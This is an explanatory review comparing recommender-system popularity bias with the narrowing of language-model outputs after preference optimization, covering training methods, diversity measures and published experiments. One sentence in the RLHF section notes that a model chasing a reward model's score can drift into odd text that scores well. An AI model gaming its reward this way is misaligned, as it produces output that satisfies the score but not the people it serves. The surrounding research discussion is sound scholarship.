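# Preference Optimization, Recommender Systems and the Loss of Diversity

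## Recommenders, preference optimization and ways to measure diversity

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue to show a particular person, such as products in a shop, songs on a streaming service or posts in a feed. Preference optimization is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Raters compare two responses to the same request, and developers train the model to produce more responses like the ones raters prefer. Both techniques use records of people's choices to determine what people see next. Critics say that recommenders steer everyone towards the same popular items and that preference optimization reduces the variety of a model's answers. If these two losses of diversity have the same causes, remedies that recommender researchers have studied since the early 2000s may also work on language models.

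*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analyses a two-week experiment that one of the five largest retailers in North America ran on its Canadian website in August 2013. The experiment covered 1.1 million visitors and about 82,000 products. Most visitors saw no recommendations. One smaller group saw a panel of products that similar customers had viewed, and another saw a panel of products that similar customers had bought. In both of these groups, total sales were more concentrated in a few kinds of product than in the group without a panel, although the average shopper did not buy a narrower range of products.

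In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 responses, 604 (80.5%) compared time to a river. The prompt came from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which had found that models from different developers repeated the river metaphor in nearly the same words. Unlike the retailer's experiment, the river count has no control group, so we can't tell from it how often people would give the same answer, or how often the models would have given it before preference optimization.

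### How a recommender works

Castells and Jannach (2023) give the standard formal statement of the recommendation task in *Recommender Systems*. For every user $u$ and item $i$, the system computes a score $f(u,i)$ that estimates how useful the item would be to that user. It then shows the user the few items with the highest scores. In practice, this involves four repeated steps.

A recommender system first logs its users' choices. Early systems collected star ratings, but most current ones record behaviour such as views, clicks, purchases and plays. These logs usually contain only positive entries, for example a mark for each item a customer bought. A missing entry may mean that the customer disliked the item or never came across it.

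Next, the system fits the scores to the log. A common method, matrix factorization, gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and multiplies the two lists together to get the score. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores agree with the recorded choices. Because only the order of the items matters on the screen, many systems train on pairs. The best-known pairwise method is Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which models the probability that user $u$ ranks item $i$ above item $j$ as

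$$P(i \text{ above } j \mid u) = \sigma\big(f(u,i) - f(u,j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training raises this probability for pairs in which the user chose $i$ and has no recorded interaction with $j$.

In the third step, display, the system sorts the catalogue by score and shows the top $k$ items; the retailer's panel showed six by default. An item that scores just below the cutoff gets no exposure.

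Finally, the system retrains on the new log, which now includes choices that its own suggestions prompted, and this creates a feedback loop. The retailer recomputed its product similarities every three days. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop. At each choice, a user picks from the recommended list with probability $\eta$, the adoption rate, and otherwise from the items they already know about. At the end of each period, the simulation refits the recommender to everything that users chose and uses the new scores to produce new lists.

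In nearly every catalogue, a few items attract most of the choices, while a very large number, called the long tail, attract a handful each. Recommenders once seemed the natural way to reach the long tail, since they can match an obscure record to the one listener who would like it. Popularity bias is the opposite tendency, to favor popular items, but researchers do not agree on its exact definition. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) found that some works use the term for any emphasis on popular items, some for lopsided training data, and some only for systems that recommend popular items more often than their popularity warrants. The last definition is the most useful here because some songs appeal to more people than others, and a system that gives a song 30% of its recommendations because 30% of listeners want it reflects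 their tastes accurately. Detecting popularity bias in this sense requires some estimate of users' tastes, to check whether popular items are shown more often than those tastes warrant.

### How a base model becomes a chatbot

A language model starts as a base model, which developers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. All later training is called post-training. Its stages vary between developers, but the open model family Olmo 3 follows a typical order, and its developers released the model after each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the sequence.

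The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example responses, with the same next-token objective as before, until it answers in a similar style. Olmo 3 has a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. The Think version trained on about 2.3 million examples that two other language models wrote, and the Instruct version trained on about 2.2 million from a broader range of sources.

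Preference optimization follows. For a prompt $x$, a rater sees two responses and marks a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. The raters may be people or, increasingly, other models. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that assigns each response a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a response winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

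$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. A reward model is only an approximation, and a language model that chases its score without restraint can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a cost for moving away from the reference model, the model from which this stage started. If $\pi$ stands for the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the reference model, the aim is to maximize

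$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

with both averages over prompts and the trained model's own responses. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. The number $\beta$ sets its strength. With a large $\beta$ the model stays close to where it began; with a small one the reward dominates. The best possible solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

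Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a reward model and without reinforcement learning. It treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the amount by which training has raised or lowered a response's probability, as if it were the reward, and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the values of this substitute reward for the winner and the loser, the loss for one comparison, as *DynamicPO* (2026) sets it out, is

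$$-\log \sigma\big(h_w - h_l\big).$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. The bracket then comes to about 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 53%. If the raters were nearly unanimous, the loss will keep pushing the two probabilities apart.

The last training stage for many current models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program determines the reward by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, so raters' preferences don't directly affect it. Olmo 3's developers ran this stage on about 105,000 prompts and left out the KL penalty. They also trained some versions by running RLVR directly on the base model, without SFT or DPO.

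This sequence makes chatbots harder to compare with recommenders, because only the stage with raters has a counterpart to clicks. A finished chatbot has also been trained to copy example responses and may have been trained on problems with a single right answer, and either could make it repetitive. Narrow output from a chatbot is therefore not evidence against preference optimization by itself.

### Matching the parts

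| Part | Recommender | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| What people receive | An item from a catalogue | A response |
| What the score depends on | The user | The prompt |
| Evidence of preference | A click, play or purchase | A rater's comparison |
| Fitted score | $f(u,i)$ | $r(x,y)$, or DPO's log ratio |
| From score to output | Show the top $k$ | Sample from the model's probabilities |
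| Next round | Refit to the new log | Train the next model |

Recommenders and preference optimization are most alike in how they fit scores. BPR and the Bradley-Terry reward model both use a logistic function of the difference between two scores, but BPR scores items for a user, while the reward model scores responses to a prompt. Engineers have started to use this similarity. *DynamicPO* adapts DPO to recommenders that run on language models, and *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) cites several search, shopping and advertising systems that borrow reinforcement learning from language-model training. The same loss function can therefore train both a shop's recommendations and a chatbot's responses. Whether it reduces diversity in both is still an open question, because they differ in their training data and in how they produce output after training.

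A rater comparing two responses sees both. A shopper who buys one kettle may never have seen the other, yet BPR can still count the unseen kettle as the loser, so an obscure item can be marked as less preferred even though nobody compared it with anything. Comparisons between responses avoid this problem, but raters can judge only what some model has already written, so an unusual answer that no model produces is never compared.

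Recommenders and language models differ more in their outputs. A ranking exaggerates small differences in score. If one song scores 0.51 and another 0.49, a list with one place always shows the first. A language model that gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49% will produce each about half the time if it samples from those probabilities unchanged. Sampling could therefore protect minority answers in a way that a top-$k$ list cannot, but only if training has left those answers some probability. A catalogue also has a fixed number of entries, whereas a prompt has practically endless possible responses, and two differently worded responses may mean the same thing.

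Retraining a shop's recommender is nearly automatic because each day's purchases go into the log. Language model developers have to decide whether to collect new comparisons for retraining, whether to use conversations with earlier models, and how much old data to keep.

Several recent works compare the two technologies, mostly for purposes other than explaining a loss of variety. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compares the short-term signals they use. Early recommenders pursued clicks and likes, which platforms later found often diverged from users' longer-term interests, and Denton and colleagues fear that ratings of single chatbot responses have the same fault. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses recommenders to warn about filter bubbles, in which a system feeds people only what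 they already agree with. It raises the concern that a personalized chatbot could make such bubbles worse, since it interprets and summarizes information as well as selecting it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) places both technologies in a longer history of how societies filter culture, in which generative AI adds automated production to automated selection.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, come closest to addressing diversity. They study an effect in which a language model picks up its users' beliefs and repeats them back until alternatives fade, and they call the echo chambers of recommender systems its closest analogy. They also point out an important difference, that recommenders optimize for each user separately while most language models optimize for all users at once. Recommenders may therefore split a population into groups, while language models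 may make it more uniform. Whether diversity rises or falls depends on whether it is measured within groups or across the whole population.

### Three levels of diversity

Individual diversity is the variety in what one person consumes or, for a language model, in repeated answers to one prompt. Aggregate diversity is the variety in what all users together consume or receive. Diversity between systems is the variety across different models. It can be low even if each model gives varied answers, because the models might all draw on the same small stock of answers. Schaeffer and colleagues measure all three separately, with one figure for the average variety within a model, one for the differences between the 15 models, and one for the whole pool of 750 responses.

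The simplest measure that works at every level is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws are the same. If option $i$ has share $p_i$, then

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

The effective number, $1/C$, is the number of equally common options that would give the same collision probability $C$. Ten equally popular songs have a collision probability of 0.1 and an effective number of 10. If one of the ten takes 91% of the plays and the others take 1% each, the effective number drops to about 1.2, even though there are still ten songs.

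A small example shows why the levels need separate names. Three listeners each play a single artist, different from the other two listeners' artists. A recommender then suggests the same hit to all three, and each listener gives it 2/3 of their plays and their old favourite the other 1/3. In the pooled plays, the hit has a share of 2/3 and each favourite has 1/9.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
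| One listener: collision probability | 1 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |
| One listener: effective number | 1 | 1.8 |
| All listeners: collision probability | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 13/27 ≈ 0.48 |
| All listeners: effective number | 3 | about 2.1 |

Every listener hears more variety than before, but the group as a whole hears less. Two random plays from the pool come from the same listener one time in three and from different listeners two times in three. The probability of a collision has fallen from 1 to 5/9 within a listener and risen from 0 to 4/9 between listeners, and the second change carries twice the weight. With $n$ equally active listeners, the weights are $1/n$ and $1 - 1/n$. On a platform with millions of users, aggregate diversity therefore depends almost entirely on how much different people's choices overlap, rather than on how varied each person's choices are.

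*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) models a recommender that pushes each person to new products, but often pushes different people to the same ones, so individual diversity can rise while aggregate diversity falls. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports the opposite result from a field experiment with podcasts on Spotify. Personalized recommendations lowered individual diversity by 11.51% and raised aggregate diversity by 5.96%, compared with recommendations of podcasts popular in the user's demographic group.

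If everyone uses the same language model with the same settings and no personalization, two people who ask the same question sample from the same probability distribution as one person who asks twice. The collision probability between users then equals the collision probability within a user, so individual and aggregate diversity cannot differ for that prompt. They can differ if people phrase their questions differently or if the model has information about who is asking.

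### Other measures, and what to compare them with

Studies of shops and streaming services more often report the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. To compute it, one sorts the items from least to most popular and plots the cumulative share of sales against the cumulative share of items. The plot is a straight diagonal if all items sell equally, and otherwise a curve that sags below the diagonal. The coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. It runs from 0, when all items sell equally, to nearly 1, when one item gets all the sales. In the example with the three listeners, the coefficient for the pooled plays rises from 0.25 to 0.42, counting all four artists.

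Unlike the effective number, the Gini coefficient depends on how many unsold items the analyst includes. Lee and Hosanagar measured purchases at a level where the retailer had 963 subcategories. A shopper who buys from only one subcategory scores 0.999, and a shopper who buys equally from two scores 0.998. The average individual coefficient was about 0.998 in every group. On that scale, even a large change in a person's habits changes only the third or fourth decimal place.

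The effective number also has variants. Schaeffer and colleagues use one based on Shannon entropy, which gives rare options more weight than the collision formula does. For their time metaphors, it yields 6.2 effective comparisons, while the collision formula gives about 3.6 from the same counts. The result depends even more on what counts as one answer. Of the 750 responses, 132 offered several metaphors, and when Schaeffer and colleagues kept only the 617 that gave a single metaphor, their figure fell from 6.2 to 1.9.

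A person or a model had to read those responses and decide which ones made the same comparison. Researchers who want to avoid this labelling use embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes for each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Mean embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two responses, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 when all the embeddings point in the same direction. This measure is closely related to the collision probability. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) generalizes "the same" to a degree of similarity between 0 and 1, which makes the collision probability the expected similarity of two draws. When the cosine similarities lie in that range, the mean embedding distance is one minus this expected similarity.

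The Vendi Score uses the similarities between responses to measure the effective number of distinct responses. For $n$ responses, one divides the matrix of pairwise similarities by $n$ and computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, which describe how the responses spread over independent directions of meaning. The score is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$. It equals 1 if all the responses are identical and $n$ if none resembles any other. Karouzos and colleagues apply it to 16 responses per prompt, so their scores can range from 1 to 16.

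Answers to the same prompt tend to have similar embeddings even when their ideas have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.11 between responses to unrelated prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs passed 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Two responses with a similarity of 0.7 have a Vendi Score of 1.5, even if they contain two distinct ideas. An embedding score is therefore more useful for comparing two models on the same prompts than for counting ideas.

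No measure settles how much variety there ought to be. A question with one right answer should have an effective number of 1, and a request for a baby name should not. Skobelev and colleagues make the comparison explicit with the collision ratio, the model's collision probability divided by that of a target distribution:

$$R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{target})}.$$

Suppose that people divide evenly among four answers, which gives a collision probability of 0.25. A model chooses one of the four 70% of the time and the others 10% each, for a collision probability of 0.52. The ratio is 2.1, so the model offers about half as many effective choices as the people do. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally varied, and a ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than the people. The ratio compares only the amount of variety, so a model that gave 70% of its answers to the wrong favourite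 would get the same score as one that favoured the answer people prefer but gave it too often.

The ratio judges language models against what people would choose, just as the phrase "more than users' tastes warrant" judges recommenders in the case of popularity bias. Both comparisons lack the trustworthy record of human choices that they need. The river image goes back at least to Heraclitus, and without such a record it is unclear whether a model that repeats it four times in five is exaggerating a human habit or reproducing one. To find out, Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot in which they paid crowdworkers to answer three prompts. They discarded it as a baseline because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

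## How recommenders concentrate consumption, and when they do not

### The feedback loop, step by step

Suppose a streaming service adds two songs on the same day and listeners would like them equally well. By chance, the first song gets 12 plays in its first hour and the second gets 8. The recommender fits its scores to the log, so the first song scores slightly higher. If the home page has room for one new song, every visitor sees only the first. Some visitors play whatever is on the home page, and few go looking for a song they have never heard of. By evening the counts might be 300 and 20. The next retraining treats this gap as evidence that listeners prefer the first song, so its score rises again.

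The loop breaks if any of its steps is missing. If listeners ignored the home page, the play counts would stay close together. If the page showed the songs in proportion to their early plays, the second song would still get 40% of the exposure. If the system scored songs by plays per showing instead of total plays, the two would get about the same score. Several corrections for popularity bias are based on this idea.

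In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar reduce the loop to a shop with two products, white and black. Left alone, a customer buys white with probability $p$. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and a customer follows the recommendation with probability $r$. The chance that the next sale is white is then

$$P(\text{white}) = \begin{cases} p(1-r) + r & \text{if white leads,} \\ p(1-r) & \text{if black leads.} \end{cases}$$

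If $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.5$, white gets 85% of new sales while it leads and 35% while black leads, so whichever color is ahead tends to extend its lead. From a level start, white ends up the lasting leader about 73% of the time and black about 27%. When black does, customers buy white half as often as they would without recommendations (35% of the time instead of 70%). Yet sales are slightly less concentrated, at 65 to 35 instead of 70 to 30, so this market would look healthier by a measure of concentration alone.

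The less popular product can keep a lead only if $p(1-r)$ is below one half. This requires customers to follow more than about 29% of recommendations when $p = 0.7$, and more than about 44% when $p = 0.9$. Below those levels, the recommender only reinforces the favourite. For example, if 90% of choices would go to white without recommendations and customers follow a quarter of the recommendations, white ends up with 92.5%.

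### Simulations with many products

The two-product shop leaves out differences in taste, which are the reason to have a recommender. Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated 50 consumers and 50 products as points on a map, where consumers prefer the products nearest to them. At the start, each consumer knows many of the mainstream products in the middle of the map and a few near their own position. A recommendation makes a consumer permanently aware of a product and temporarily makes the product more attractive. The standard recommender is a collaborative filter, which finds the customers with the most similar purchases and recommends what they bought most. A second version divides each product's score by its total sales to avoid obvious recommendations.

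| What the shop recommends | Gini coefficient of sales |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| Collaborative filter | 0.81 |
| Collaborative filter that discounts popular products | 0.74 |
| The median seller | 0.61 |
| The lowest seller | 0.45 |
| A list of the top five sellers | 0.85 |

Even the filter that discounts popular products raised concentration in 84% of runs. It can't recommend a product that nobody similar has bought, however well the product would suit the customer. But it raised the average number of different products each person bought from 1.67 to 1.83, so individual diversity rose while aggregate diversity fell. With the standard filter, people bought fewer different products (1.47 on average), and both kinds of diversity fell.

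Much of the concentration came from persuasion. When Fleder and Hosanagar removed the temporary boost in attractiveness, so that recommendations only made people aware of a product, the standard filter raised the Gini coefficient by 1.4% and the discounting filter lowered it by 1.4%. With a very strong boost, consumers bought products further from their tastes than before. How much a real recommender concentrates sales should therefore depend on whether users treat its suggestions as information or as default choices.

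Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied the effect of repeatedly retraining a recommender. They simulated 100 users who each consumed one item new to them at every step, while ten more items joined the catalogue. In one set of runs the recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and in the other it trained at every step from the eleventh onward, on data that its earlier recommendations had influenced. They measured how alike two users had become with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number at least one has consumed. Two users who have consumed ten items each, five of them in common, score 5/15, or 0.33.

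People with similar tastes should consume some of the same items, so Chaney and colleagues compared the overlap under each recommender with the overlap under an ideal one that knew everyone's true preferences. After a single training, similar users briefly overlapped more than under the ideal recommender, then returned to its level. With repeated training, every method except random recommendation pushed the overlap above the ideal, and it kept growing without a matching gain in users' enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose consumption had become most like their nearest neighbour's. This is likely because a model with a limited number of dimensions fits unusual tastes badly and treats people who have them as if their tastes were more typical.

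This experiment also separates two effects that are both called "homogenizing": making users more similar to one another and concentrating consumption in a few items. Matrix factorization and a method based on item attributes made users about equally similar, but matrix factorization left consumption much more concentrated. Users can be similar even when sales are not concentrated. If every customer bought the whole catalogue in equal amounts, all customers would be identical and the Gini coefficient would be zero.

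Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from real data, about a million film ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds they trained a recommender, let every user pick from its list (with higher-ranked films more likely) and added the picks to the data. Their argument for why popularity should grow is a weighted average. If a log of $N$ interactions has average item popularity $P$, and $K$ new interactions have average popularity $P + \theta$, the new average is

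$$P + \frac{K\theta}{N+K}.$$

If 900 old interactions have an average popularity of 100 and 100 new ones average 150, the overall average rises to 105. If the next recommendations are again more popular than this average, it rises further. The formula assumes that $\theta$ is positive, which the simulation tests. With all three methods, the average popularity of recommended films rose over the rounds, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's list fell. The change was steepest with the pairwise method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking.

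Men had supplied about three quarters of the ratings, so their ratings dominated the population's overall mix of genres. Over the 20 rounds, the mix in women's profiles moved towards the overall mix, while the mix in men's profiles moved slightly away from it. Women's profiles also moved further from their starting point than men's did. These changes were in the record of people's tastes, since the simulated users had no tastes of their own that could change. The users also could not find films outside the recommended list. Mansoury and colleagues therefore show what happens to a minority when a recommender controls everything people choose, and most real platforms have less control.

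### Adoption and time

Barlacchi and colleagues let their simulated users choose for themselves some of the time. They used two real datasets, Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020 (1,021 customers and 1,448 items after filtering) and Last.fm listening from 2006 to 2008 (366 listeners and 9,254 artists). They fitted and tested the recommender on six months of each dataset, then ran the simulation for 24 months. Each day, a simulated user made as many choices as the real person had.

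Barlacchi and colleagues ran eight recommenders at adoption rates (the chance that a choice follows the recommender) of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Users who followed the recommender picked from a list of 20 items. Otherwise, they picked from a personal set of candidates made up of 40% items popular with all users at the time, 40% their own past favourites and 20% items they had never tried. Each recommender retrained every month on all choices so far, except simulated choices more than twelve months old.

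At the end of the two years, Last.fm listeners who followed more recommendations had clearly more diverse histories, whichever recommender they used. On Amazon the same effect was mild, and some recommenders slightly reduced individual diversity at intermediate adoption rates. Aggregate diversity differed more between the two datasets. In the Amazon simulation, the Gini coefficient of total sales rose with adoption for most recommenders, and under SpectralCF it rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between customers. On Last.fm, total listening barely became more concentrated, and overlap rose by at most 15%. The Last.fm simulation had about 25 artists per listener, while the Amazon simulation had about 1.4 items per customer, so listeners had far more room to follow recommendations without converging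 on the same artists.

Barlacchi and colleagues then held adoption fixed and followed each simulation month by month. Individual diversity fell steadily on both platforms at every adoption rate. They conclude that the gain in individual diversity in the first comparison is illusory and that the feedback loop reduces diversity over time.

The second half of this conclusion is hard to accept as it stands. The decline also appears at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so it can't be due to the recommender alone. The rule for independent choices is a more likely cause, because it draws 80% of the candidates from current hits and the user's past favourites, which creates its own feedback loop. Isolating the effect of recommendations requires comparing different adoption rates in the same month. In that comparison, the Last.fm listeners who followed more recommendations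 still had more diverse histories at the end.

The measure may also account for part of the decline. Barlacchi and colleagues compute each person's Gini coefficient over only the items that person has consumed. Someone who has bought five different items once each scores 0, which is perfect diversity, and buying coffee repeatedly after that can only raise the score. A listener who divides their time equally between two artists scores the same as one who divides it equally among 200. With SpectralCF, diversity on Last.fm rose mostly because listeners spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, which Barlacchi and colleagues rightly decline to call exploration.

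### Field experiments against three baselines

Simulations show what a feedback loop can do under the modeler's assumptions. Field experiments use real customers, but much of the disagreement between their results comes from the different baselines they compare the recommender with.

Among the large experiments, only the Canadian retail trial by Lee and Hosanagar compares recommendations with no recommendations at all, which is the cleanest comparison. Both kinds of recommendation panel concentrated total sales, and the one based on purchases did so more strongly. Records of which products people bought together suggest that this happened because recommendations led individual shoppers into product categories that were new to them, but led similar shoppers into the same ones. This agrees with the simulation of a filter that discounts popular products, in which people explored more but still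 converged.

In this trial, views and sales of niche products went up, but those of popular products went up by more. If a niche product goes from 10 sales to 11 while a hit goes from 100 to 130, the niche product sells more, but its share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 7.8%. A small producer might welcome such a recommender even though diversity falls by every measure of concentration.

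Other experiments compare personalized recommendations with a list of popular items. Fleder and Hosanagar had anticipated that this comparison would reverse the result. In their simulated shop, a collaborative filter raised the Gini coefficient when there had been no recommendations before, but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.82 when it replaced a bestseller list.

The podcast experiment on Spotify, reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, fits this pattern. Its control group received lists of popular podcasts, so people in the same demographic group started with the same suggestions. Personalized suggestions differed from person to person, which would explain why aggregate diversity rose. Each person's own listening narrowed, presumably because the system recommends more true crime to someone who already likes it. The effects also reached parts of the app that the experiment had not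 touched, which suggests that recommendations can change what people look for on their own.

A second Spotify study from the same year, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* by Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, concerns music. Barlacchi and colleagues cite it as evidence that recommendations reduce the diversity of a person's listening over time, which is consistent with the podcast experiment. However, recommendations can also be linked to narrow listening because people with narrow tastes are easier to recommend music to and so rely on recommendations more.

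In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated how viewing would change if Netflix replaced its current recommender with a simpler one. They fitted a statistical model of viewing choices to 35 days of data from about two million American subscribers, with a catalogue of roughly 7,000 titles. The model uses variation in what the recommender happened to show to separate how much a person wants to watch a title from how much a recommendation adds. They then replaced the recommendations in the model and recomputed what people would watch. Their main measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the same quantity as the collision probability. The last column converts it into an effective number of titles.

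| Replacement for the current recommender | Chance of watching anything on a given day | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Gini coefficient | Effective number of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% | −30% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% | −27% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% | +3% |

A popularity list would cut the effective number of titles by almost a third but barely change the Gini coefficient. The effective number is calculated from squared shares, which depend mostly on the biggest hits, whereas the Gini coefficient depends on the whole ranking of 7,000 titles. A researcher who reported only the Gini coefficient would conclude that personalization made no difference to concentration on Netflix.

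Random recommendations have no popularity bias, so the last row is the closest the model comes to testing for it. Under random recommendations, viewing would be only 2.5% less concentrated than it is now. Most of the concentration on Netflix would therefore remain if recommendations did not depend on popularity, since people would still want the hits and find them. However, the model infers what people want from viewing habits that years of recommendations and advertising had already influenced, so it counts any earlier effect of the feedback loop as taste.

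Zielnicki and colleagues tested the model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly showed some categories more often and others less, in eight groups of about a million users each. The predicted shifts in viewing correlated with the observed ones at 0.86. This supports the model's predictions of what people watch instead when recommendations change slightly, but gives weaker support for its predictions about replacing the whole system. The matrix factorization in the comparison was also a basic, untuned version. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it.

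The third baseline is an older version of the same recommender. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, and the other received every improvement that engineers released during the period. None of the improvements was meant to make viewing more diverse. Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, fell by 5.7% in what Netflix recommended and by 1.2% in what people watched. Viewing changed less, as one would expect when people can also search for a hit or continue a series they have started.

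Almost all of the share lost by the most popular 5% of titles went to moderately popular ones, and the less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests a hit when it has too little data to tell who would like something else. Better algorithms need less data, so they make this mistake less often. Moderately popular titles have the most to gain, because the hits already reach the people who want them and the rarest titles have too few viewers for even a good algorithm to learn from. Subscribers with the improved system also watched 1.2% more distinct titles, so in this experiment individual variety, at least by that simple count, rose along with aggregate diversity.

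All of these researchers also worked for Netflix, and the experiment did not test Netflix without recommendations. But it is evidence against the idea that personalization inherently concentrates consumption, since two months of ordinary engineering reduced the concentration.

### What is established and what depends on the setting

The evidence only partly establishes that recommenders homogenize consumption. The best-supported claim is that showing everyone the most popular items concentrates consumption more than personalized recommendations do. This holds in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, the podcast experiment and the Netflix model. Good evidence also shows that the retail panels of 2013 concentrated sales compared with no recommendations. No experiment of this kind has compared current recommenders on large platforms with no recommendations. The nearest substitute is the Netflix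 model's comparison with random recommendations, in which the estimated effect is a few per cent.

Individual and aggregate diversity also don't always rise and fall together. The retail trial and the discounting filter show that people can explore more while the market narrows, and the podcast experiment shows that they can explore less while it broadens.

The choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the decision to have a recommender. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, ItemKNN, a simple method that recommends items similar to those a person already consumes, directed some attention to niche items, while SpectralCF concentrated Amazon purchases almost entirely on the top of the ranking. Systems that match items by their attributes instead of by customers' behaviour seem to have a different effect. Lee and Hosanagar, reviewing earlier research, report that *Will the Global Village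 Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) found that such a system increased both aggregate diversity and the overlap between customers. Chaney and colleagues' distinction allows for this combination of more similar customers and less concentrated sales.

These experiments do not isolate search as a baseline. Shops sell a wider range of products online than through catalogues or in stores, which writers on the long tail have attributed partly to recommenders. But an online shop also has a search box and a larger stock, and Lee and Hosanagar point out that studies comparing sales channels cannot separate these causes.

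The evidence is thinnest on the feedback loop. The retail trial lasted two weeks and the Netflix experiment two months. Simulations run for longer, but most research on popularity bias does not include retraining the model. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods only on fixed data. The claim that small leads grow over years of retraining therefore rests mainly on simulations, in which researchers set how willing the simulated users are to follow recommendations.

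## How much diversity language models lose, and at which training stage

The early evidence that preference optimization narrows a model's output came from comparing one model before and after RLHF. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter base model LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts. They fine-tuned it on example summaries (SFT), then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and ran RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model.

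They scored each set of 16 summaries in three ways. The RLHF model's summaries of a post were much less varied on two of the scores, a count of distinct words and phrases, corrected for length, and the mean embedding distance between summaries. The third score, which uses a separate model to judge whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

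Kirk and colleagues also measured diversity across posts, using one summary per post. RLHF reduced this diversity only slightly, but they interpreted the drop as a sign that the model was slipping into one style whatever the post was about. The reward model can't be the only cause, because when they used it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT output on the first two measures.

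Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF in initial experiments on models that follow general instructions. They suspected that their diversity measures were the reason, because the measures suit outputs of about a sentence, while instruction-following models write long answers and RLHF makes them longer. They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model, but diversity per post fell further and quality fell too.

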